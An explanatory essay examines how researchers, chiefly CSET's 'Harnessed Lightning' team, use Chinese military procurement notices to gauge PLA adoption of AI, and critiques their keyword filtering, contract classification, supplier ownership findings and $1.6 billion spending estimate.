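# Procurement and contract records as evidence of military AI adoption

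## What military purchasing records are and what they can show

Military procurement is how armed forces buy goods and services, from fuel and office supplies to software and weapons. The process produces documents as a unit describes what it needs, invites offers, picks a supplier and announces the choice. Many governments publish some of these documents so that companies can compete for the work. Researchers have begun to use them to find out how far a military has got with artificial intelligence. Much of this work concerns China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), talk freely about their plans for AI but say very little about what they already have.

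PLA leaders describe modernization in three overlapping phases: mechanization (armored vehicles and other modern platforms), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization, in which the PLA wants to rebuild its forces around AI and autonomous systems. President Xi Jinping urged faster "military intelligentization" at the Communist Party congress of 2017. But speeches and doctrinal articles are evidence only of what their authors hope for. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) drew on speeches, doctrine, technical papers and arms exhibitions, and concluded that she could not assess with high confidence whether, or how widely, the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy.

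*Harnessed Lightning*, an October 2021 report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 AI-related contracts among 66,207 notices. PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published the notices between March 30 and December 1, 2020. The report argued that most existing literature dealt with states' aspirations, while policymakers needed to know about technology the PLA could already get. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, Fedasiuk (2021) summed up the reasoning with an old saying: "Show me your budget, and I'll tell you your strategy." C4ADS's *Open Arms* (2019) had already drawn on 8,430 Chinese military procurement announcements, but it used them as part of a wider map of the defense industry and its foreign trade, without CSET's focus on AI.

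### The documents behind one purchase

A Chinese unit that wants software to find vehicles in drone video may start by publishing a requirement, which describes the gap it wants to fill, or an inquiry, which asks suppliers for prices. It then solicits bids through a notice usually called a request for proposals (RFP) in English. Buyers have the most reason to be specific in an RFP, because a company can't make an offer on a vague description. For example, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

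If several companies bid, the buyer publishes an award notice that names the winner, typically as "number one" in a list of two or three. If the buyer considered only one company, it publishes a sole-source notice. Both kinds of notice include a title, a date, the large organization the buyer belongs to and a body of text. According to the data description CSET released with its report, 331 of the 343 AI-related notices gave a supplier in their text, 232 gave an intended end user and 205 gave a price. Technical specifications are scarce, and in some notices the PLA has replaced words with a row of Xs. RFPs tend to be more informative about the product and award notices about the deal, so a researcher who has only one of them will miss some of this information.

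The purchasing process can continue after an award notice. Many of these notices carry a deadline, typically the last day for vendors to respond to a bid or protest an award, and one of the titles in CSET's sample is "Announcement of bid evaluation results". The buyer can also change or cancel the purchase afterwards, and publishes a separate notice when it does.

| Notice | Number in CSET's 2020 collection | What a reader typically learns | What it is evidence of |
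|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 5,620 | A need or technical gap | Someone wants the product |
| Inquiry | 12,931 | A product the buyer is pricing | Someone wants the product |
| Bid solicitation (RFP) | 10,691 | Specifications, often budget and timetable | Someone wants the product and is ready to pay |
| Award after bidding | 17,239 | Buyer and winner, often end user and price | The buyer has chosen a supplier |
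| Sole-source award | 3,847 | The same, with no competitors | The buyer has chosen a supplier |
| Modification or annulment | 2,845 | A change to an earlier notice, or its withdrawal | The purchase changed or died |
| Other | 13,034 | Varies | Varies |

Awards make up just under a third of the collection. The counts don't show how many of them were later annulled, because Fedasiuk and colleagues put modifications and annulments in one category and do not link them to particular awards.

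### Why a secretive military publishes them

The PLA wants to buy from companies it doesn't know. State-owned enterprises (SOEs), including a handful of very large defense groups, have long supplied most of its needs, but those groups have struggled with the technologies that intelligentization requires. Much of China's AI talent works in universities and young private firms. The government tries to draw them into military modernization through a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi raised to a national strategy in 2015. Start-ups without contacts in the procurement office need a way to find out about projects before they can bid on them.

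The PLA published more procurement information as it pursued this policy. In 2011 it released a list of its equipment suppliers for the first time, as part of a reform that would let civil manufacturers bid for military orders, according to Military Periscope's *Reforms Aimed At Military Suppliers* (2011). In January 2015 it opened a weapons procurement website, which the department in charge said was meant to promote civil-military integration and break down procurement barriers, according to Defense Mirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015). Two years later the PLA's arms-buying department released information on more than 2,000 projects, worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million), and invited private companies to take part, Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post. More recent RFPs are surprisingly frank about sensitive areas such as space and cyber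 operations. Probasco and colleagues think this is probably because the PLA is trying to reach commercial vendors outside its traditional industrial base.

If this explanation is right, the notices are less likely to be for show than a missile in a parade, because the PLA writes them for suppliers and a misleading specification would attract the wrong bids. They would also lean heavily toward things that commercial firms can sell. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system in more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs, but this doesn't mean that the PLA has stopped buying major weapons.

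### From wanted to used

Adoption, in the sense of regular use by military units, is the last step in a chain. Somebody wants a product, orders it, takes delivery and issues it to units, which then use it. Requirements, inquiries and RFPs are evidence of the first step. In November 2024, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together. The tender showed that some part of the PLA wanted such dogs, but not that it had any. An award notice is evidence of an order. Fedasiuk and colleagues go a little further, describing awards as systems the PLA "sought to acquire and ostensibly received". They need the word "ostensibly" because no later type of notice in their collection confirms delivery.

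One contract reported by Fedasiuk and colleagues shows how much a purchasing record can leave unclear. In 2020, they write, the PLA Ground Force awarded 4Paradigm, one of China's largest business-AI companies, a contract for a "battalion and company command decision-making model and human-machine teaming software". *Biden administration concerned about U.S. investments in Chinese tech companies* (2021), a Washington Post story that ran in the Bowling Green Daily News, identified the buyer as the PLA Armored Forces Academy, a school for soldiers who drive tanks, although the software's name suggests use by officers in the field. The story dated the notice to September 2020. A 4Paradigm spokesperson told the Post that the company's products were "designed and intended only for civilian uses" and that it did not have the license required for military supply. She had nothing to add when asked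 whether the company was denying that the contract existed, and no one at the academy answered the phone.

Going through the chain with this case:

- *Wanted.* Yes. A military school wanted software to support command decisions at battalion and company level.
- *Ordered.* Very probably. The notice is good evidence, and the company avoided the question when it could have issued a denial.
- *Delivered.* Unknown.
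- *Issued to units.* Unknown, and the buyer was a school, which might have wanted the software for teaching or research. James Mulvenon, a PLA specialist whom the Post interviewed, thought it could become part of the battlefield network as the academy carried out research and developed new tools. That is a forecast about a later stage.
- *Used.* Unknown.

Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the US Commerce Department added 4Paradigm to its Entity List in March 2023 over national security concerns. The list restricts the sale of American technology to the companies on it. The listing shows how the US government viewed the company, but not whether any officer ever used the program.

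Evidence for the last three steps would have to come from elsewhere. A follow-on order for maintenance or training on the same product would be suggestive, as would footage from an exercise or a soldier's account of using it. Such evidence is scarce for military AI in China generally. The security company Recorded Future (2025) examined generative AI in PLA intelligence work and judged that the PLA was likely in the early stages of adoption, but that it remained unclear how widely the PLA would eventually use the technology and how well it would work.

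### Two arguments for starting with purchases

Fedasiuk and colleagues give two reasons for trusting procurement records. First, contracts are "strong signals of both intent and capability", because a military that spends limited resources on a commercial product must think it useful. Second, the procurement process shapes what China's military can acquire, as it does in the United States.

The signaling argument is fairly convincing about intent, because a unit that orders AI software can't spend that money on something else, whereas an officer who praises AI in a journal gives up nothing. But larger purchases are stronger signals, and these contracts were small, ranging from about $1,300 to $3 million. China's official procurement records also treat state-owned defense companies as extensions of the PLA. The biggest single buyer in the AI sample was one of these companies, the China Aerospace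 Science and Technology Corporation, a space and missile group with 82 of the 343 contracts. An order from one of its institutes may reflect an engineer's need for a component more than a general's plan.

Purchasing records are much weaker evidence of capability, because a buyer pays for what it expects to be useful and finds out later whether it was. An award can mislead in at least three ways.

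A purchase may be a trial. Probasco and colleagues read the small budgets and three-to-six-month timetables in the requests for proposals they studied as signs of experiments and prototypes, and many prototypes are never adopted.

A project may fail after the contract is awarded. Some of the 2020 awards for target-recognition software went to universities and state institutes that, by CSET's account, were still in the early stages of developing the technology. In those cases the PLA had ordered research, which often fails, and a buyer has no obvious reason to publish a notice when it does.

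The product may also be an ordinary one with a fashionable name. In November 2020 a PLA university awarded a contract for an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" to an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou. When Fedasiuk and colleagues looked up the wholesaler, they found three related products on display, all made by another firm, priced between $6,000 and $56,000, and advertised as able to track web visits and search histories "intelligently". The wholesaler may have supplied something more sophisticated, but on the public evidence it could equally have been a standard network monitor. The PLA's vocabulary makes this problem worse. Kania points out that "intelligentization" covers not only AI but also weapons with adaptive control, which adjust themselves as conditions change. Because the leadership has made intelligentization a goal, buyers and sellers both have a reason to put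 the word in a contract title.

The rules give solid support to the argument that the purchasing process affects what the PLA ends up with. A private Chinese company needs permits and certifications to bid for military work, and these vary with the contract's sensitivity and classification, according to a 2014 document that CSET translated as *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*. A firm that can't get them can't legally sell, however good its algorithms. But enforcement seems loose. Mulvenon told the Post that he had known Chinese companies to sell to the PLA without the license. Outsiders also can't see a good deal of the buying. A later article in War on the Rocks argues that a decade of procurement reform and military-civil fusion has left opaque state conglomerates dominant and oversight ineffective. The published process might therefore shape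 only the more open, commercial part of Chinese military AI.

The procurement process shapes the records as well as the purchases. In May 2020, within the months that CSET sampled, the PLA announced a pilot program under which civilian agencies would carry out procurement projects for the Air Force and several other bodies (Su and Guo, 2020, *Chinese military tries to entrust civilian agencies to carry out procurement projects*). Such a change can alter the number and wording of notices even if demand for AI stays the same.

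### How other open sources compare

Despite these limits, procurement records are no worse than the alternatives, since each of the other sources has its own gap. Fedasiuk and colleagues used most of those sources to supply details missing from the notices.

Doctrine and military journals are the best guide to how the PLA would use AI if it had it, and they explain purposes that contract titles don't. Research papers are closer to the technology. For example, PLA and defense-industry engineers have published target-recognition methods with accuracy above 80 percent, which is evidence that they got that result in experiments, mostly on overhead images of stationary objects. Patents suggest what a supplier is able to build. The company that won a 2020 contract for "intelligent satellite simulation software" held several patents on automatic control in satellites, which makes the order look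 less like ordinary software relabeled as "intelligent". The CSET team used job advertisements, company websites and ownership records to help work out what kind of business each supplier was. All of these sources can exist without a military customer.

Budgets would naturally complement purchasing records, since they cover everything a military pays for, not just what it chooses to advertise. They work reasonably well for the United States, where analysts have estimated AI spending from Pentagon budget documents. But China publishes little budget detail. The PLA hasn't published equipment's share of its budget for any year after 2017, and it doesn't break down equipment spending any further.

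Chinese strategists often write about AI in command and control, which means directing forces in battle, and expect it to transform decision-making. Yet only 15 of the 343 contracts, about 4 percent, involved command and control. The PLA may be discussing AI for command while mainly buying drones and maintenance software. Fedasiuk and colleagues instead favor the explanation that important command projects are classified and so missing from the sample, and they fill the gap with advertisements from companies that claim the PLA as a client. The 15 contracts are consistent with both explanations, and choosing between them depends on what one already believes about the notices that outsiders cannot see.

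## How "Harnessed Lightning" selected and sorted its contracts

The count of 15 command-and-control contracts depends on which notices the CSET team treated as AI and which military use it assigned to each one. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) explains both sets of decisions and gives enough numbers for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

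The team narrowed its collection in four steps.

| What was left | Records | What the team had done |
|---|---|---|
| All notices, March 30 to December 1, 2020 | 66,207 | Collected them |
| Equipment awards | 21,086 | Set aside requirements, inquiries, RFPs and other notices |
| Public awards | 18,354 | Set aside awards marked confidential or secret |
| Keyword matches | 523 | Searched contract names for 14 terms |
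| AI-related contracts | 343 | Read the matches and removed 180 |

"Equipment" is a loose word here. The 18,354 public awards include software, toilet seats, ball bearings and complete CH-4 combat drones.

Most of the 14 keywords were broad, such as "intelligent", "algorithm", "automatic", "autonomous", "unmanned", "prediction", "robot", "learning" and the English abbreviation "AI". The authors began with explicit phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then added vaguer terms over several rounds to miss fewer contracts. The vaguer terms also matched many irrelevant contracts. "Learning" matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" matched factory machinery. The authors therefore reviewed the names and descriptions of the 523 matches by hand.

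"Harnessed Lightning" had no settled definition of AI to rely on. The US Defense Department defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is broad enough to cover decades-old autopilots. Chinese defense engineers often mix up the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems. The paper therefore used a broad rule and kept most contracts that described something as "intelligent". It included off-the-shelf drones, intelligent power distribution and automatic weather monitoring. It excluded drone wing parts and manufacturing molds, as well as "automatic drilling equipment" and "intelligent welding systems", which had no clear connection to AI.

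It's hard to tell how "Harnessed Lightning" separates AI contracts from others in the closer cases. Among the ten worked examples in the appendix, a research package that includes algorithms for projectile penetration depth, using seismic wave imaging, counts as AI, but a study of prediction methods for low-emission gas turbines does not. Judging by the titles, both are engineering calculations that might or might not involve machine learning. The full notices may have made the difference clear, but the appendix gives no reasons for individual cases.

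"Harnessed Lightning" may have included at least one contract because of how its title was translated. A unit that probably belongs to the Xichang Space Launch Center ordered the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software management system. In Chinese technology policy, "autonomous and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) is a stock phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. If the English title translates that phrase, the center was probably replacing foreign software, and the contract matched only because "autonomous" was a keyword.

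### How good the filter was

Two standard measures for a search like this are precision, the share of selected records that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant records that the search selected.

The keyword search matched 523 contracts, and Fedasiuk and colleagues judged 343 of them relevant, a precision of about 66 percent. The other third were false alarms, which do little harm when people read every match. The 66 percent figure measures the precision of the keywords, not of the final sample of 343. The sample's precision is unknown because "Harnessed Lightning" reports no second, independent reading of the 523 matches.

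Nobody measured recall either. That would have required reading a random sample of the 17,831 public awards that matched no keyword. If one in a hundred of those was AI-related, the search missed about 178 contracts, more than half as many as it found. Even if a sample of 300 contained no AI contracts, the 95 percent upper limit on that share would still be about 1 percent.

The search looked only at names, so it probably missed some contracts. It would have missed an award for "speech recognition software" or "neural network equipment" unless the name also contained one of the 14 terms. The keyword "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) added nothing, since it contains the Chinese for "intelligent" (智能), which was already on the list. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used a language model and a far longer list, which includes speech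 recognition and neural networks, and had a person settle disagreements.

AI's share of the public awards depends on which contracts are counted. The 343 contracts make up 1.9 percent. Counting all 523 matches would raise the share to about 2.8 percent, while leaving out the 121 contracts for vehicles, many of which may be ordinary remotely piloted drones, would lower it to 1.2 percent. The exact figure of 1.9 percent therefore doesn't deserve much weight. CSET's finding that AI was a small fraction of purchasing holds under all three counts, at least for published awards and unless the search missed a great many contracts.

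### Sorting by use, and the check with Elicit

"Harnessed Lightning" sorts its 343 contracts into seven military uses, which the authors chose after reviewing the contracts, and labels any that didn't clearly fit "Other". It calls this sorting "necessarily a subjective, iterative process". To make it more robust, the authors used Elicit, a research assistant that the lab Ought had built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Elicit chose its own label for each contract, using the authors' labels for some of the other contracts as examples.

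Elicit's labels at first matched the authors' in 50 percent of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, recoded some of the data and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the paper used the author's.

The author had seen where Elicit disagreed before changing any labels, so the second figure is not an independent test. Suppose the two agreed on 50 of 100 contracts. If the author reviewed the other 50, decided Elicit was right about 12 and adopted its labels, agreement would rise to 62 percent without Elicit getting any better. The new labels could also serve as examples in the second run, which would make Elicit's labels match the author's more closely. The review may well have improved the labels, but the 12-point rise doesn't measure by how much.

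The first figure is more informative, though Elicit had already learned from the authors' labels. Going by the final counts, a program that always answered "vehicles" would have agreed with the authors on 35 percent of the contracts, and one that guessed at random in proportion to those counts would have agreed on about 20 percent. So Elicit did much better than guessing but still disagreed half the time. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was weak by later standards, so many of the disagreements may have been its mistakes. Having a second person label the same contracts without seeing the first set of labels would have helped to show how many.

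CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021) reproduces a comment from the newsletter ChinAI, which called the first result a "funny detail" but credited the *Harnessed Lightning* authors for double-checking. The credit is fair, since they could have left the 50 percent out. But the check, as they describe it, covered the sorting by use. They relied on their own reading alone to decide what counted as AI, which matters more for the headline share.

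### What the contracts were for

| Use | Contracts | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | A $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | A system for processing text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | A $275,000 packaging system for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | An early-warning platform for cyber threats |
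| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A simulation service for Naval Aviation University |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A system to help commanders carry on with fewer people after casualties |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning software to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Testing of an "intelligent" accelerator card |

Vehicles lead by a wide margin, but the method favored them in two ways. "Harnessed Lightning" counted off-the-shelf drones without needing evidence that they could fly themselves, and it acknowledges that remotely piloted and truly autonomous aircraft are hard to tell apart in the notices. Its search also caught every public award with the Chinese word for a drone (无人机) in its name, because that word begins with the keyword for "unmanned" (无人). Target recognition and command and control had no keyword of their own, so those 29 contracts must have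 matched some other keyword, such as "algorithm" or "intelligent", and the search would have missed any contracts without one. The low counts for these two uses may therefore reflect the search method as well as secrecy.

The order of the smaller groups means very little. If Elicit and the authors still disagreed on 38 percent of the 343 contracts, or about 130, moving a handful would change the order of the groups below maintenance. The groups also overlap. The report lists a contract for a "microwave reconnaissance jamming" drone as an example of electronic warfare, but it could just as easily have gone under vehicles.

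Electronic warfare is also where the report's text differs most from its own counts. The conclusion says that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum. In the body, these make up 8 percent of the AI contracts, well behind vehicles, and the report gives no breakdown by use for the other purchases. The slip matters because one of the report's main conclusions is that the PLA will use AI to jam and blind American sensors and networks.

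In *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, an op-ed for Breaking Defense, Fedasiuk wrote that "dozens" of the contracts were for cognitive electronic warfare, meaning jamming and counter-jamming that adapts by itself. The report's category for such contracts has only 29 entries, and some concern public opinion or cybersecurity. The report lists seven electronic-warfare contracts from identifiable PLA units, including one for a "power amplifier and smart pressurizer". Another is for equipment that automatically switches optical fiber lines, which normally keeps a network running when a cable fails, although Fedasiuk wrote in the same op-ed that none of the contracts focused on building resilient networks.

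The PLA may well be serious about jamming. The military textbooks and research papers that the report quotes are better evidence of this than the purchases, which add only a little.

### Which parts of the military bought AI

The PLA's five main service branches made 20 percent of the public awards but 55 percent of the AI-related ones.

| Buyer | AI share | AI-related | Public awards |
|---|---|---|---|
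| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| Strategic Support Force (space, cyber and information warfare) | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |
| All five branches | 5.0% | 188 | 3,726 |
| Everyone else | 1.1% | 155 | 14,628 |

"Everyone else" covers state-owned defense companies, research institutes, military academies and regional commands. An award from a service branch was nearly five times as likely to involve AI as an award from this group, probably because state companies need large numbers of parts for their products, while the branches buy more finished equipment. Both the 1.9 percent and 5 percent figures are correct, but the second applies only to the branches.

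The branches also compare differently by share than by raw count. The Air Force published only 199 equipment awards of any kind, and ten of them were for AI, a slightly higher share than the Navy's. Its low count of AI contracts reflects how little it published, so it isn't evidence for Fedasiuk and colleagues' claim that the Air Force "appears much less interested" in buying AI than the Ground Force or the Navy. The Rocket Force has the second-highest share, but it awarded only four AI contracts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

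### Who sold it

Five buyers placed 290 of the 343 contracts. The 331 contracts that name a supplier were spread across 273 suppliers, most of which won only one. The most active private supplier, an electromechanical equipment company in Langfang, won four.

"Harnessed Lightning" researched each supplier's ownership using its "About Us" page, its job advertisements, and Chinese financial and due-diligence sites. It classified a supplier by its type of owner if the supplier claimed as its parent, or appeared to be majority-owned by, a state-owned enterprise (SOE), a university or an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the main state research body). The remaining 166 suppliers, or 61 percent, were classified as private companies. About a quarter of all suppliers were subsidiaries of SOEs.

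That is a sensible procedure for 273 mostly obscure organizations, but "private" here means little more than having no apparent majority state ownership. A supplier with a minority state stake would still count as private, and so might one whose state owner was well hidden. "Harnessed Lightning" notes that many suppliers had received money, equipment, staff or information from the state, directly or indirectly.

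The numbers in "Harnessed Lightning" don't support two of its statements. The report says that 61 percent of contracts went to private companies, but that figure is the share of suppliers that were private (166 of 273). If each of the 331 contracts went to one supplier, the private share of contracts could be anywhere from 50 to 68 percent. It may well be below 61 percent, since six of the eleven suppliers with the most contracts were universities. The executive summary on CSET's website also describes most of the suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010, but only 108 suppliers, or 40 percent, were both private and founded since 2010. Those 108 are about two-thirds of the private companies, so the summary seems to have applied a finding about private suppliers to all suppliers.

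### Why the export-control finding drew attention

"Harnessed Lightning" compared the 273 suppliers with three US government lists: the Commerce Department's Entity List, a Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese military companies, and a Defense Department list of companies with possible ties to the Chinese military. Only 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on any of them.

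The finding that 251 companies with military AI contracts faced no specific restriction drew attention because the US government was trying to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons. One of them, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, won a contract in August 2020 to supply intelligent sensors to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which was on the Defense Department's list. A business directory describes it as mainly a distributor of imported instruments, including products from the American companies Agilent and Fluke.

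In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, Fedasiuk argued that adding more names to the lists would not be enough. Each listing takes months of planning, and a misspelled name can make it useless. Just seven officers reviewed every application to sell to listed companies. He proposed screening sales by type of technology instead of by customer.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reversed the finding. It reported that just 22 of the 273 companies were *not* under Commerce Department restrictions, when 22 was the number that were, and so made the controls look very thorough.

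The 8 percent figure appears to leave out suppliers whose parent company was listed. A chart in the report separates the two cases, and for one of the three lists, only 83.5 percent of suppliers were neither on the list themselves nor had a parent on it. The remaining suppliers number about 45, twice the headline number. A large majority were still unrestricted, but a company's absence from these lists shows only that they would not have stopped it from buying American technology, not that it bought any. The report gives several examples of suppliers that used American technology but no estimate of how common this was.

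Later studies found the same gap. In a 2022 follow-up study, none of the seven companies chosen to supply American-designed AI chips was on the Entity List, according to a FedScoop article reposted by CSET. McFaul and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions.

### Totals that don't match

Fedasiuk and colleagues give three different totals for public notices of all kinds: 49,493 in the text, 49,913 in a table and 45,868 in the appendix. Only the table's figure adds up with the 14,024 confidential and 2,270 secret notices to the overall total of 66,207, so 49,493 is probably a typing error. The appendix figure is about 4,000 lower than the table's, which the paper doesn't explain. It may cover only the notices with detailed text.

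The number of public awards also differs, from 18,354 in the text to 18,573 when the rows of the table are added up. This matters more in principle, because "Harnessed Lightning" divides by this number to get the AI share, but the share rounds to 1.9 percent with the first total and 1.8 percent with the second.

An endnote also misstates the combined value of the 205 contracts with a known price. It gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, or $49 million, but those two amounts differ by a factor of about ten. At the average price of 1.7 million yuan given in the text, 205 contracts come to roughly 350 million yuan, which is about $49 million. The error doesn't affect the report's estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, because that estimate isn't based on contract prices.

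## What the spending estimate and the missing records do to the findings

Fedasiuk and colleagues based their $1.6 billion estimate on China's official 2021 defense budget of $209 billion. They assumed that equipment accounted for 41 percent of the budget, as in 2017, when China last published a breakdown. That gives about $86 billion for equipment. AI made up 1.9 percent of the public equipment awards in their sample, and 1.9 percent of $86 billion is about $1.6 billion.

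The endnote with this calculation presents the result as spending in 2020, although the $86 billion is a figure for 2021. This error makes little difference, and neither does the choice of budget. China's official budget omits several kinds of military spending, but using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $252 billion for 2020 instead raises the result only to about $2 billion.

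The estimate depends mainly on the assumptions that AI's share of notices equals its share of spending and that secret purchases resemble public ones. The body of CSET's report makes the estimate conditional on public contracts reflecting the PLA's priorities, but the summary on CSET's website omits that condition.

### What the prices suggest

The first assumption, that AI's share of the spending matches its share of the notices, is hard to believe. It would hold only if the average AI contract cost about as much as the average equipment contract. But an order for toilet seats and an order for combat drones each count as one award, and the equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter jets.

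The 205 AI contracts with a known price total $49 million, or about $240,000 each. If all 343 contracts averaged that much, they would total $82 million for eight months, or about $123 million for a year, which is a thirteenth of the published estimate of $1.6 billion. For a year of contracts signed at this rate to total $1.6 billion, the average contract would have to cost about $3.1 million, slightly more than the most expensive one in the sample.

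Missing prices alone probably can't explain the gap. Even if the 138 contracts without a price were ten times as expensive as the others, the annual total would be only about $570 million.

| Method | AI spending per year |
|---|---|
| Average known price, applied to all 343 contracts | $0.12 billion |
| The same, with unpriced contracts ten times as expensive | $0.57 billion |
| 1.2% of equipment spending (leaving out vehicle contracts) | $1.0 billion |
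| 1.9% of equipment spending (the published estimate) | $1.6 billion |
| 2.8% of equipment spending (counting every keyword match) | $2.4 billion |
| 5% of equipment spending (the service branches' AI share) | $4.3 billion |

The $123 million estimate covers only the public awards that CSET collected, and Fedasiuk and colleagues don't claim to have a complete purchase history. It also depends on the assumption that the months from December to March resemble the rest of the year. And it combines the PLA's own purchases with those of state-owned companies, which were many of the buyers. When such a company orders an "intelligent" sensor for a satellite and then sells the satellite to the PLA, the satellite's price presumably includes the sensor's cost, so adding the two purchases together would count that money twice.

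Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor because the PLA probably spends more on AI research than on finished products, and because its most expensive AI projects are probably classified. These are good reasons to think the true figure could be higher. But the authors also inflated the estimate by counting off-the-shelf drones as AI and giving small software orders the same weight as much larger purchases. The estimate isn't a true floor, because it could be too high if the doubtful assumptions are wrong. The PLA may well spend more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, since a few large secret programs would be enough, but we can't establish that from the notices. The prices support a floor of $49 million over eight months, and only if the contracts really were for AI and the buyers didn't cancel them.

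### The comparison with the United States

CSET's summary describes Chinese military investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The full report bases this comparison on a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China. The upper figure comes from a 2019 CSET study by Acharya and Arnold, which estimated that China spent no more than $2.7 billion on defense-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The lower figure is a low estimate of equipment purchases, so the two figures don't form a valid range for either kind of spending.

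The two countries' figures also cover different technologies. Fedasiuk and colleagues put US military spending on AI at $800 million to $1.3 billion in 2020, with a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Their Chinese count includes drones, as they acknowledge in an endnote. Including such systems for both countries gives a different comparison from excluding them for both.

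| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI without vehicles or autonomy | about $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| AI with vehicles and autonomy | about $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

The two countries spent about the same amount under the narrow definition. The United States spent between one and a half and three times as much as China under the broad definition, which Fedasiuk and colleagues used for China. Both comparisons rely on the weak Chinese estimate. Replacing that estimate with the $123 million from contract prices would put American spending at least twenty times higher under the broad definition, but that comparison would be just as unfair, because the American figures come from budgets that include research and large programs.

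Prices are also lower in China. The authors write that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, but they appear to have misread the OECD's conversion rate, under which a little over four yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. At the exchange rate they use elsewhere, about seven yuan to the dollar, the same amount of money buys roughly 1.7 times as much in China. Adjusting for this would raise $1.6 billion to about $2.7 billion, near the bottom of the broad American range, though general price levels are a poor guide to what military equipment costs. Spending parity is therefore possible, but these data can't confirm it.

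### Why records are missing

About a quarter of the notices in CSET's 2020 collection, 16,294 of 66,207, are marked confidential or secret. The PLA classified 52 percent of its requirements and 30 percent of its bid solicitations but only 12 percent of its awards. The PLA may be more secretive about what it lacks than about what it has ordered, or many secret requirements may lead to awards that never appear in any form, in which case the 12 percent understates how much buying is secret. No notice in the collection is marked top secret, China's highest level.

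Classified awards could change the spending estimate a lot without changing AI's share of notices much. If 10 percent of the classified awards in the collection were for AI, about five times the public rate, AI's overall share would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 percent, but those awards could have cost almost any amount.

The spending estimate assumes that secret purchases look like public ones, which CSET could have partly tested. According to the report's appendix, every notice in the collection has a name, including the classified ones, so the same keyword search would have worked on the classified awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues report no such result. The names may be too bland to reveal much, but a rough count would still have shown whether the classified awards resemble the public ones.

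The records may also miss AI work in major programs, a term the US government uses for programs expected to cost more than $2.79 billion in procurement. That threshold is over 900 times the largest AI contract in the Chinese sample. Target-recognition software that comes inside a missile would appear, if at all, under the missile's name. When a military institute's own staff write software, there is no supplier to announce.

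Vague titles can cause errors in either direction. "Smart management systems" could be a planning tool for commanders or a program for running a warehouse. Of the 343 AI notices, 111 don't list an end user, so the researcher can't use that information to interpret a vague title.

Resellers affect conclusions about where technology comes from more than they affect the count. In the summer of 2020, the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy bought ship-tracking data from Elane, a Beijing company that advertises a service relying on 108 satellites owned by the American company Orbcomm. Fedasiuk and colleagues found the link to Orbcomm in Elane's marketing. A researcher who had only the award record would probably have recorded a purely Chinese transaction. Unclear ownership also makes the finding that most suppliers were private less certain.

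### Command and control

Missing records matter most for command and control, which has only 15 contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues attribute the low count to secrecy, which is reasonable, since command software can reveal how a military plans to fight. But they also treat the 121 vehicle contracts as a sign of priority. The counts can't be evidence of the PLA's priorities if a high count is taken to show that it cares about an application and a low count that it cares enough to hide the contracts.

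The 15 contracts show that some buyers ordered products of this kind and that secrecy wasn't total. The lack of other contracts can't show that the PLA spends little on AI for command or that it has a large hidden program. The public record would look much the same if the PLA's own institutes were writing the software, if the keyword search had missed the contracts, or if commanders didn't yet trust the products enough to buy them.

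The company advertisements that the authors use in place of the missing records are inconclusive evidence of military AI adoption. DataExa, which sells software for organizing military information, lists the Strategic Support Force as a client, but a client list doesn't show which product the client bought. Another company, StarSee, published a demonstration in June 2020 that appears to track Chinese aircraft near an American destroyer off California. The demonstration looks more like a staged scene than a system in service.

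Later notices somewhat weaken the case that secrecy explains the missing records. Probasco and colleagues found public requests from 2023 and 2024 for command and decision-support systems, so the PLA doesn't classify the whole subject. It could still classify the awards that follow, although in 2020 it classified awards less often than requests.

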